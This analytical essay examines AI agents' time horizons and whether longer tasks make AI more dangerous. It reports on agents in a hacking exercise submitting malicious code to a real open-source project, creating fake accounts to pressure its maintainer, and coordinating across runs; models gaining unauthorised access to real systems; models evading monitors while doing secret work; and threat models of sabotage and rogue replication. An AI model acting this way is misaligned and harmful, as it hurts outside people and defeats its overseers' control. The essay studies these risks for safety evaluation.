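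Leaving out the unclear cases could bias the success rate in either direction, since a researcher may abandon a bad result or accept a good one without comment. Suppose the classifier can't determine the outcome of 20 tasks in 100, and 37 of the other 80 succeeded, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

OpenAI extended the figures to October in a November report, also called *Research acceleration*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

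METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of human time | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
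| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The third row supports using human time as a unit. METR's tasks have a slope of about 0.6, so success falls with length about as quickly on OpenAI's everyday research as on METR's tests. (The slope was far flatter for the job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.) A slope estimated from two groups of tasks is weak evidence, but longer work does seem to be harder for agents in at least one real workplace. The level doesn't carry over, since the 50% horizon here is about two hours, not a week.

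The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, among tasks of similar length, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Using METR's slope, this difference is equivalent to making a task about 16 times longer. A manager at OpenAI who wants to know whether an agent will succeed should therefore consider the kind of task before its length.

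OpenAI's measure is also stricter than METR's in one respect. OpenAI doesn't count a success if a person intervened. METR doesn't allow intervention either, but it writes its instructions so that nobody should need to intervene. Under OpenAI's measure, if a researcher types one vague sentence and has to correct the agent ten minutes later, the agent loses credit for what was partly the researcher's fault. According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting them would more than double the success rate on such tasks.

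This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement covers well-defined tasks under human direction. Much of what researchers delegate is not well defined, and the November success rates are for work done without direction along the way. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop".

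### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks data like OpenAI's show that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that benchmarks imply with horizons calculated from work inside OpenAI and Google. Google's figures come from its published model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts a model's ECI score into a METR-style time horizon. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the scenario *AI 2027* are larger, at 111 and 114.

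Naam also compares the companies' internal horizons with the inferred 80% horizon of the leading model from any company on September 1, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The 12 minutes look plausible, since the rough calculation from OpenAI's two success rates gave 16.

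The 26.7 hours look much less plausible. METR's published 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, was a little over one hour. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would take about four and a half doublings in seven months, or one every six or seven weeks. But press accounts of METR's November results give a doubling time of 3.6 months and a 50% horizon of about a work week. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the corresponding 80% horizon would be seven to ten hours.

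The 33-fold figure holds up better. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, and multiplying nine minutes by 41 gives about six hours, both slightly below what METR's November headline implies. (This assumes that Naam used the same internal horizons in both comparisons.) So the conversion from ECI scores, which critics have attacked, probably isn't the main problem with the smaller ratios.

Naam's choice of 80% success has more effect. At 50%, a 40-hour horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, roughly half the gap at 80%. The choice matters even more for growth. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly than forecast between June and October. In the table above, the 80% horizon rises by only three minutes between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubles and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly triples.

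One explanation for the sluggish 80% horizon is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for a fix that needs a password the agent doesn't have. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but nobody removes them from a working day. They put a ceiling on the success rate, and the ceiling matters most at high reliability. The next table repeats the calculation on the assumption that a fixed share of tasks of every length is impossible, and counts success only on the rest:

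| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | 50% horizon, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 5.7 hours |

If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon triples in seven months, so it doubles in a little over four months, which is close to METR's doubling time. The impossible share can't be that high for checks on training runs, because agents succeeded at 79% of those, but it might be for exploratory research. It would be fairly easy to estimate the share by giving skilled people a sample of the tasks that agents had failed.

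In an addendum, Naam responds to the point about impossible tasks and to the criticisms that ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic might simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. An Anthropic lead would undermine the comparison with the leading model of September 1, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, because those compare each company's models with that company's own data.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic, saying the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. This measure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates, because "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself.

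Success rates are also hard to compare over time because researchers change what they delegate. OpenAI says researchers are handing over higher-level and longer tasks as agents improve. Suppose they delegated only routine work in March, and agents completed 40% of it. By October, agents complete 80% of the routine work, but half of the delegated tasks are now hard ones, of which they complete 20%. The overall success rate is then 50%, only 10 points higher than in March, although the rate on routine work rose by 40 points. Conversely, The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models had stayed the same.

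The most doubtful step is treating METR's hours and OpenAI's hours as the same unit. METR measures the time a worker with little prior context would take. OpenAI says only that its hours are those of "a human", but that human is presumably the researcher who delegated the task and already knows the code. When METR compared the two kinds of worker on its own repository, maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might therefore take a newcomer 1 to 3.5 hours. That difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. METR's comparison covered only four jobs, so this correction is very rough, but it is large enough that no one should read the 33 as a measure of how much worse agents are at real work.

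Naam is right that anyone who hears "one week" and expects to hand an agent a week of their own work will be disappointed. OpenAI seems to agree, since Newsroom America reports that the company found its models weaker on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Naam's further claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the charts show depends on an 80% horizon that impossible tasks and changes in what people delegate could easily distort.

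### Tasks that need judgment

METR has begun to test some of what its automatic scoring leaves out. In November, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment, which they chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs.

METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Perhaps a design can meet the minimum standard without being one that anybody at METR would want to run. The ratings suggest improvement, but we can't tell how much.

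The philosophical argument scoring task, on which models did worse than people, is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) used to test Claude Mythos 5.1 and METR (2026) used again for Opus 5.5. If human ratings are the standard, a model's score depends on how closely it agrees with the raters. That is a reasonable test where experts mostly agree, but where they don't, a model could score poorly for holding a defensible minority view.

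Other tests show the same weakness in longer work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Such errors are easy to miss because the agent can do excellent work toward the wrong goal. METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities with these tests, but thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

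By the autumn, METR's view had changed less than the test scores had. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, mainly because of its results in a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. But METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It based these assessments partly on questionnaires and interviews with Anthropic's staff, so even the group that invented the time horizon doesn't use test hours alone to judge what a model can do in real work.

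Results on judgment tasks may also never show a clear trend. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. To compute a time horizon for such work, METR would need many tasks, such as designing evaluations, that take people an hour, a day or a month, and enough experts to grade every attempt.

### Converting one kind of hour into the other

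The same word covers quite different things in these studies:

| Setting | Whose hours | Source of the times | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's software tasks | A skilled newcomer's | Timed attempts, or estimates for many long tasks | A program records a pass |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | "A human's", perhaps an OpenAI researcher's | Estimates | A classifier finds that the agent succeeded with nobody stepping in |

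In October, METR's horizon at 50% success was 18 times OpenAI's implied horizon. Dividing by 18 is an unreliable way to convert test-task hours into hours of real work, because the ratio describes one company in one month and doesn't show the roughly 16-fold difference in length between training-run checks and inference code. The ratio will probably change, too. Between March and October, OpenAI's implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while METR's doubled every 3.6 months. If both rates continued for a year, the ratio would rise to about 35, though some of that rise might only reflect people delegating harder work.

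A company could find a better conversion factor by timing both its own researchers and skilled newcomers on a random sample of delegated tasks. The same reviewers would grade the people's work and the agents' work without knowing which was which. Tasks that everyone failed would suggest how many are impossible. At METR's hourly rates, timing one newcomer on each of 100 three-hour tasks would cost $15,000 to $30,000 before bonuses, much less than OpenAI's researchers spend on agents in a single day.

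Even a good conversion factor for AI research would be wrong for some of the dangers that METR's horizon is meant to help people anticipate. An AI trying to break into a server has a clear goal, has no prior knowledge of the system and learns at once whether it has got in. This task is much closer to METR's test tasks than to a researcher's vague request, so dividing the AI's horizon by 18 would make it look far safer than it is.

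## Are longer tasks more dangerous?

Longer tasks are more dangerous only where the harm takes a lot of connected work. An AI that fails at nearly everything beyond a few hours probably can't keep itself running for months while people try to shut it down, so a short time horizon gives some reassurance about that danger. It gives almost no reassurance about a quick act of sabotage, or about harm that many copies of an AI can split into small tasks. A long horizon doesn't show that an AI is dangerous, because harm also depends on what the AI will attempt and what it has access to.

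### Ruling out danger with a short horizon

A short horizon rules out a danger only if causing the harm would take a skilled person weeks of work and an AI with a horizon of a few hours will hardly ever complete a project that long.

METR argued this way in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR considered whether AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, which could set off a rapid and badly controlled jump in AI ability. It also considered "rogue replication", where an AI gets the money and computers it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to either outcome.

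The new model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated how long a horizon OpenAI's models might reach in the next six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, and allowed for OpenAI having had similar models in-house before the release. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other extrapolation methods would give an upper limit below 20 hours.

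It considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for an AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI at that level would still fail more than half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. To speed up research tenfold, it would have to work with very little checking. If reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time people would have needed to write it themselves, the work can't go ten times faster. For rogue replication, the AI would have to carry out complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for it.

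METR also treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on real-world ability, because agents had done worse in messy settings than on tests. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. This upper limit leaves a smaller margin of safety for hacking, which is closer to METR's test tasks.

The hours were only part of the case. METR also read the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI said that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities or trained it directly to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR relied on these statements without verifying them. It also assumed that no breakthrough would interrupt the trend.

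### After the horizon passes the limit

The projection aged quickly:

| | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| METR's worst case for OpenAI, April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Upper limit under most extrapolations | 20 hours |
| Leading models, November 2026 | About a work week |

Opus 4.6 came close to the worst case in METR's projection two months early, though the projection covered only OpenAI's models and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. If a work week means 40 hours, the leading models now have twice the time horizon that METR was willing to call safe.

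So METR can no longer use this argument for them, but that doesn't mean they are capable of rogue replication. Rogue replication requires the ability to complete long tasks, but having that ability is no evidence that a model can replicate. The Codex-Max report judged 20 hours too short without saying how many would be enough. METR still thought this autumn that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

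Once evaluators can no longer rule out a danger because a model's time horizon is short, they need other evidence. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a plan to assess each AI company as a whole, not just a single model, using real-world impacts and information from the company as well as tests and extrapolation.

A horizon can rule out danger only if it reflects the best the AI can do. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt and found only modest gains beyond five million. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, instead limits its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable from year to year. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon for them.

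That is a sensible way to track a trend, but a low figure under such a limit would be little guide to what an attacker with a bigger budget could do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models got steadily further through simulated attacks each time the computing power they used was multiplied, with no sign of leveling off.

### Quick sabotage

Leaking a password takes a person seconds, and disabling a safety check may take changing one line of code. An outsider would first have to complete a long project to get in, but an AI that a company puts to work on its own systems would not, because staff have already given it an account and permission to change things.

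The Codex-Max report leaves general sabotage at AI companies out of its assessment. METR had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer. This is probably the most important gap in the argument that short time horizons imply low risk, because an AI can do this kind of damage well before it can manage a month-long project.

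Quick, easy sabotage may also be harder to catch than a long, difficult plot. In one of METR's experiments, a model solved a biology problem while secretly working on a mathematics problem, and a second AI monitored its reasoning. The monitor was better at detecting secret work that took many tokens or that the model often got wrong.

Time horizon is still relevant here, though. In a similar experiment with software tasks, METR found that models with longer horizons were better at both evading monitors and acting as monitors. A more capable model may be a more dangerous saboteur even if the sabotage itself takes only a minute.

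### Many short tasks and many attempts

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task, but the total amount of work may matter more for harm. Suppose an agent does an hour's worth of human work searching a program for security flaws, and has a 1% chance of finding a serious one. If an attacker runs it on a thousand programs, it will find about ten serious flaws, even if its time horizon is only an hour.

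Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the search for security flaws can often be divided into smaller tasks. It cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) in under three weeks. This suggests that the models did a great deal of work, but it doesn't show that any model could complete a single year-long task. The work helped defenders in this case, but attackers can divide theirs in the same way.

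A small chance of success can also add up over repeated attempts. METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6, gives an AI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon about a 3% chance of completing a project that takes a person a month. If the attempts were independent, a hundred of them would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an agent often passes a given task every time or fails it every time. Suppose an AI has a 3% success rate because it can always break into three networks in a hundred and never into the others. A hundred attempts on one network will probably all fail, but one attempt on each of the hundred networks will yield three break-ins. Retrying therefore helps a criminal who will rob anyone much more than it helps a spy who needs one ministry's files. Failed attempts can also alert the target, whereas failures in METR's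 tests have no consequences for the agent.

### What UK AISI's incident adds

In July 2026, some AI agents attacked real people during a hacking exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to find things such as a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

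In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. This is the agent's running time, so it doesn't make the attempt a 34-hour task in METR's sense. Several steps, such as opening an account or writing to a maintainer, take a person minutes. The attempt was serious because the agent persisted, and a time horizon doesn't measure persistence.

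Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. METR's distinction between one long task and many short ones is less useful if agents can pass progress from one short run to another.

To find out how common such behavior is, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the model's written reasoning in runs where it didn't go through with an attack:

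| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
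| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5 made the attempt 200 times as often as its successor, Mythos 5.1. A newer model is very unlikely to have lost that much ability, so the difference must come mostly from the models' propensity to make the attempt. Ranking them by time horizon would not show this difference.

The two zeros in the table also have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so a more capable version might attack. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, a reason that would still apply to a more capable version.

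These rates might not hold outside a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often, and they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% rate hard to interpret.

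In a separate experiment, one instruction prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks without making the model any less able to carry them out. Järviniemi and colleagues took the real incident, stopped it just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 samples.

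How long an agent runs may affect risk regardless of how long its tasks would take a human. As Mythos 5 continued with the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this. If a model's judgment gets worse over a long run, letting it run unsupervised for days is risky even when each job is short. Assessing that risk requires knowing how long the agent runs, which METR rightly keeps separate from the time horizon.

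Access can change just as suddenly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In all four, Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

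### Hacking on a scale of human hours

Hacking is the best test of whether tasks that take humans longer are more dangerous, because several groups have measured time horizons for it and there is some evidence from real software. In the earliest of these studies, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts, summarized in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its own set.

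| Study | Doubling time | Horizon of the best models tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peters, mid-2025 | About 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% success |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours at 50% success |
| UK AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months since late 2024, at 80% success | Later models are at the limit of the tests |

The growth rates since 2024 are fairly close to one another and to METR's for software. As recently as November 2025, UK AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, but its later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

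The levels agree much less well. Peters found a horizon of six minutes for models tested in June 2025, while Lyptus Research found three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, from early 2026. An increase that large in about eight months would mean doubling every seven weeks, which neither study found. A more likely explanation is that the two studies used different human times. Many of Peters's came from hacking competitions that record how quickly the fastest team solved a problem. On the forum LessWrong, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why the study's horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

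A government that wanted to act once hacking horizons reached, for example, eight hours would have to specify whose measurements it would use, because Opus 4.6 would have passed that threshold on METR's software tasks but not on Lyptus Research's hacking tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April 2026, exceeded what UK AISI could measure. UK AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It also completed both of UK AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. Those networks had no active defenders, and the agent started with access to them.

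Epoch AI assessed the same model without using hours, by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. UK AISI also found both models well above its trend, so the measurements in hours did reflect a real jump in the ability to write exploits.

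Human completion time is less informative about finding flaws in the first place. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as companies used Mythos Preview to check their own software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is unclear.

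Neither the hours nor the index shows how much damage the models could do to real targets. Epoch AI mentions skeptics who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but caused no catastrophe when it was released. UK AISI says its horizons don't show how models would perform against defended systems.

How dangerous longer tasks are depends in large part on defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which most novices, and many people with technical skills, failed hard hacking challenges even with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot to help. People with no hacking expertise can now solve all of those challenges using AI agents. RAND adds that tests like these leave out what defenders gain from AI. If a company uses the same model to find and fix a flaw first, the attack fails even though the attacker's time horizon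 is unchanged.

### The best defense of hours

Defenders of the time horizon can accept nearly all of this. They only have to claim that hours measure ability, which any autonomous harm requires, rather than danger itself. Because a new instruction can change what a model will attempt and a wrong setting can change what it can access, a cautious evaluator might assume the worst about both and ask what the model could do. UK AISI still prefers human times for that question because it considers them more objective than other measures of difficulty.

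The July incident partly supports them. Where practical obstacles are the main thing preventing attacks, more capable models should attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain the rise from 8% in Opus 4.8 to 60% in Mythos 5, and from zero in GPT-5.5 to 32% in GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved. A rule tying internet access to the time horizon might have prompted an earlier review.

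This is a good argument for using the horizon as an alarm, but any score that ranks models by ability, such as Epoch AI's index, could serve as one too. Hours are more useful than other scores only if someone can compare a model's horizon with the time a particular harmful project would take. When horizons were under three hours, a rough estimate of that time was enough, since rogue replication would surely take a person much longer. With a horizon of 40 hours, the estimate has to be much more accurate. Suppose rogue replication would take a skilled person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives today's leading models about a one in 17 chance of managing it, which is too high to rule it out.

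## Would the number of steps be a better unit?

The number of steps would be a worse general unit than human hours, because a step has no fixed size. In UK AISI's simulated network attacks, one model did better on an attack with 32 steps than on one with seven. Step counts are more useful for finding where an agent gets stuck in a known plan. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps could also explain why time horizons have grown so fast, though agents' failures don't fit the simplest version of that calculation.

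### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps and an agent fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, whatever happened earlier, its chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the number of steps it can complete at that rate:

$$p^n = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

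With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values give:

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long because the error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete.

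*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. If a model's score on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the gains shrink, but the length of task it can finish doubles each time. This would also give some meaning to doublings of a time horizon, since each would correspond to halving the error rate.

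### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its success rate on tasks of human time *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so *T* is a half-life. An agent with a four-hour half-life completes half of four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and an eighth of twelve-hour tasks. The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

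The 80% horizon is *T* × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about a third of *T*, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of *T*. With METR's original seven-month doubling time, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

Ord drew these curves over METR's charts for six agents. The curves fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse, and Ord judged the overall fit to be about equal. Ord preferred the half-life model because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two, but did not test the fit formally. But METR's 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, and under the half-life model they should be only about three times shorter. The model fitted METR's human baseliners even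 worse. Their 50% horizon was 90 minutes, so the model implies a success rate of about 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight times as long, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which replaces *t*/*T* in the formula with (*t*/*T*)^*k*. A *k* of 1 gives the half-life model, and a *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. *k* was below 1 for every AI, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

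The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the predictions are:

| | Half-life model | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, slope 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 71 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

The Weibull and METR curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. For autonomy risk, the curves' disagreement about tasks much longer than an agent's horizon is more worrying. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, METR's curve gives about a one in 17 chance of completing a harmful 1,000-hour project, and the Weibull curve gives one in 120. The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate and gives one in 33 million, which would make the agent seem very safe.

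### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Ord's second conclusion may be wrong too. The curve compares tasks of different lengths, so it can't show what happens to the failure rate during any one task.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work on easy tasks and a 50% chance on hard ones, and that half the tasks of every length are easy. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. A constant failure rate across all tasks would give 70%, 49% and 34%. The combined curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, even though the failure rate doesn't fall within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves a stronger version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*: curves of the kind METR and Ord fit can't rule out a failure rate that rises within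 every task, however accurate the data.

Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent repeats a task, its runs usually all succeed or all fail. If failures came from random slips that were equally likely on every task, mixed results would be much more common.

The arithmetic of steps can still hold when an agent fails only at steps it can't do, but the result means something different. Suppose an agent never slips, but it can't do 1% of all steps, and these are scattered at random among tasks. It still completes half of all 69-step tasks, because half contain none of those steps, but it gets the same result every time it repeats a given task.

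One way to test whether the failure rate within each task is constant is to compare the ordinary 50% horizon with the 50% horizon for four successes out of four. If the rate is constant, passing a task four times out of four is exactly as hard as passing a task four times as long once, so the four-out-of-four horizon should be a quarter of the ordinary one. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the mix is the same at every length. Zhao cites estimates by Merlet Echavarría from METR's data that the ordinary horizon is only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-out-of-four horizon. This suggests that failures accumulate faster than in proportion to task length, the opposite of what Ord now thinks.

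Zhao's own analysis also points that way for all five leading models in METR's 2025 data. In the version 1.1 data, however, the result disappears for all ten leading models if one counts only tasks on which METR timed people. The conclusion also depends on the first hour of a long task being no harder than a one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether that is true, because no task in it comes in two lengths.

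### Experiments that vary the number of steps

Researchers can make a task longer without otherwise changing it if they build it from simple, repeated steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and planning the task needed, so a model could fail only by carrying out the plan badly.

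Almost every model got the first step right. But when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as they put more wrong answers into the record, so seeing their own errors seems to have made the models more error-prone. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering didn't become more error-prone, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

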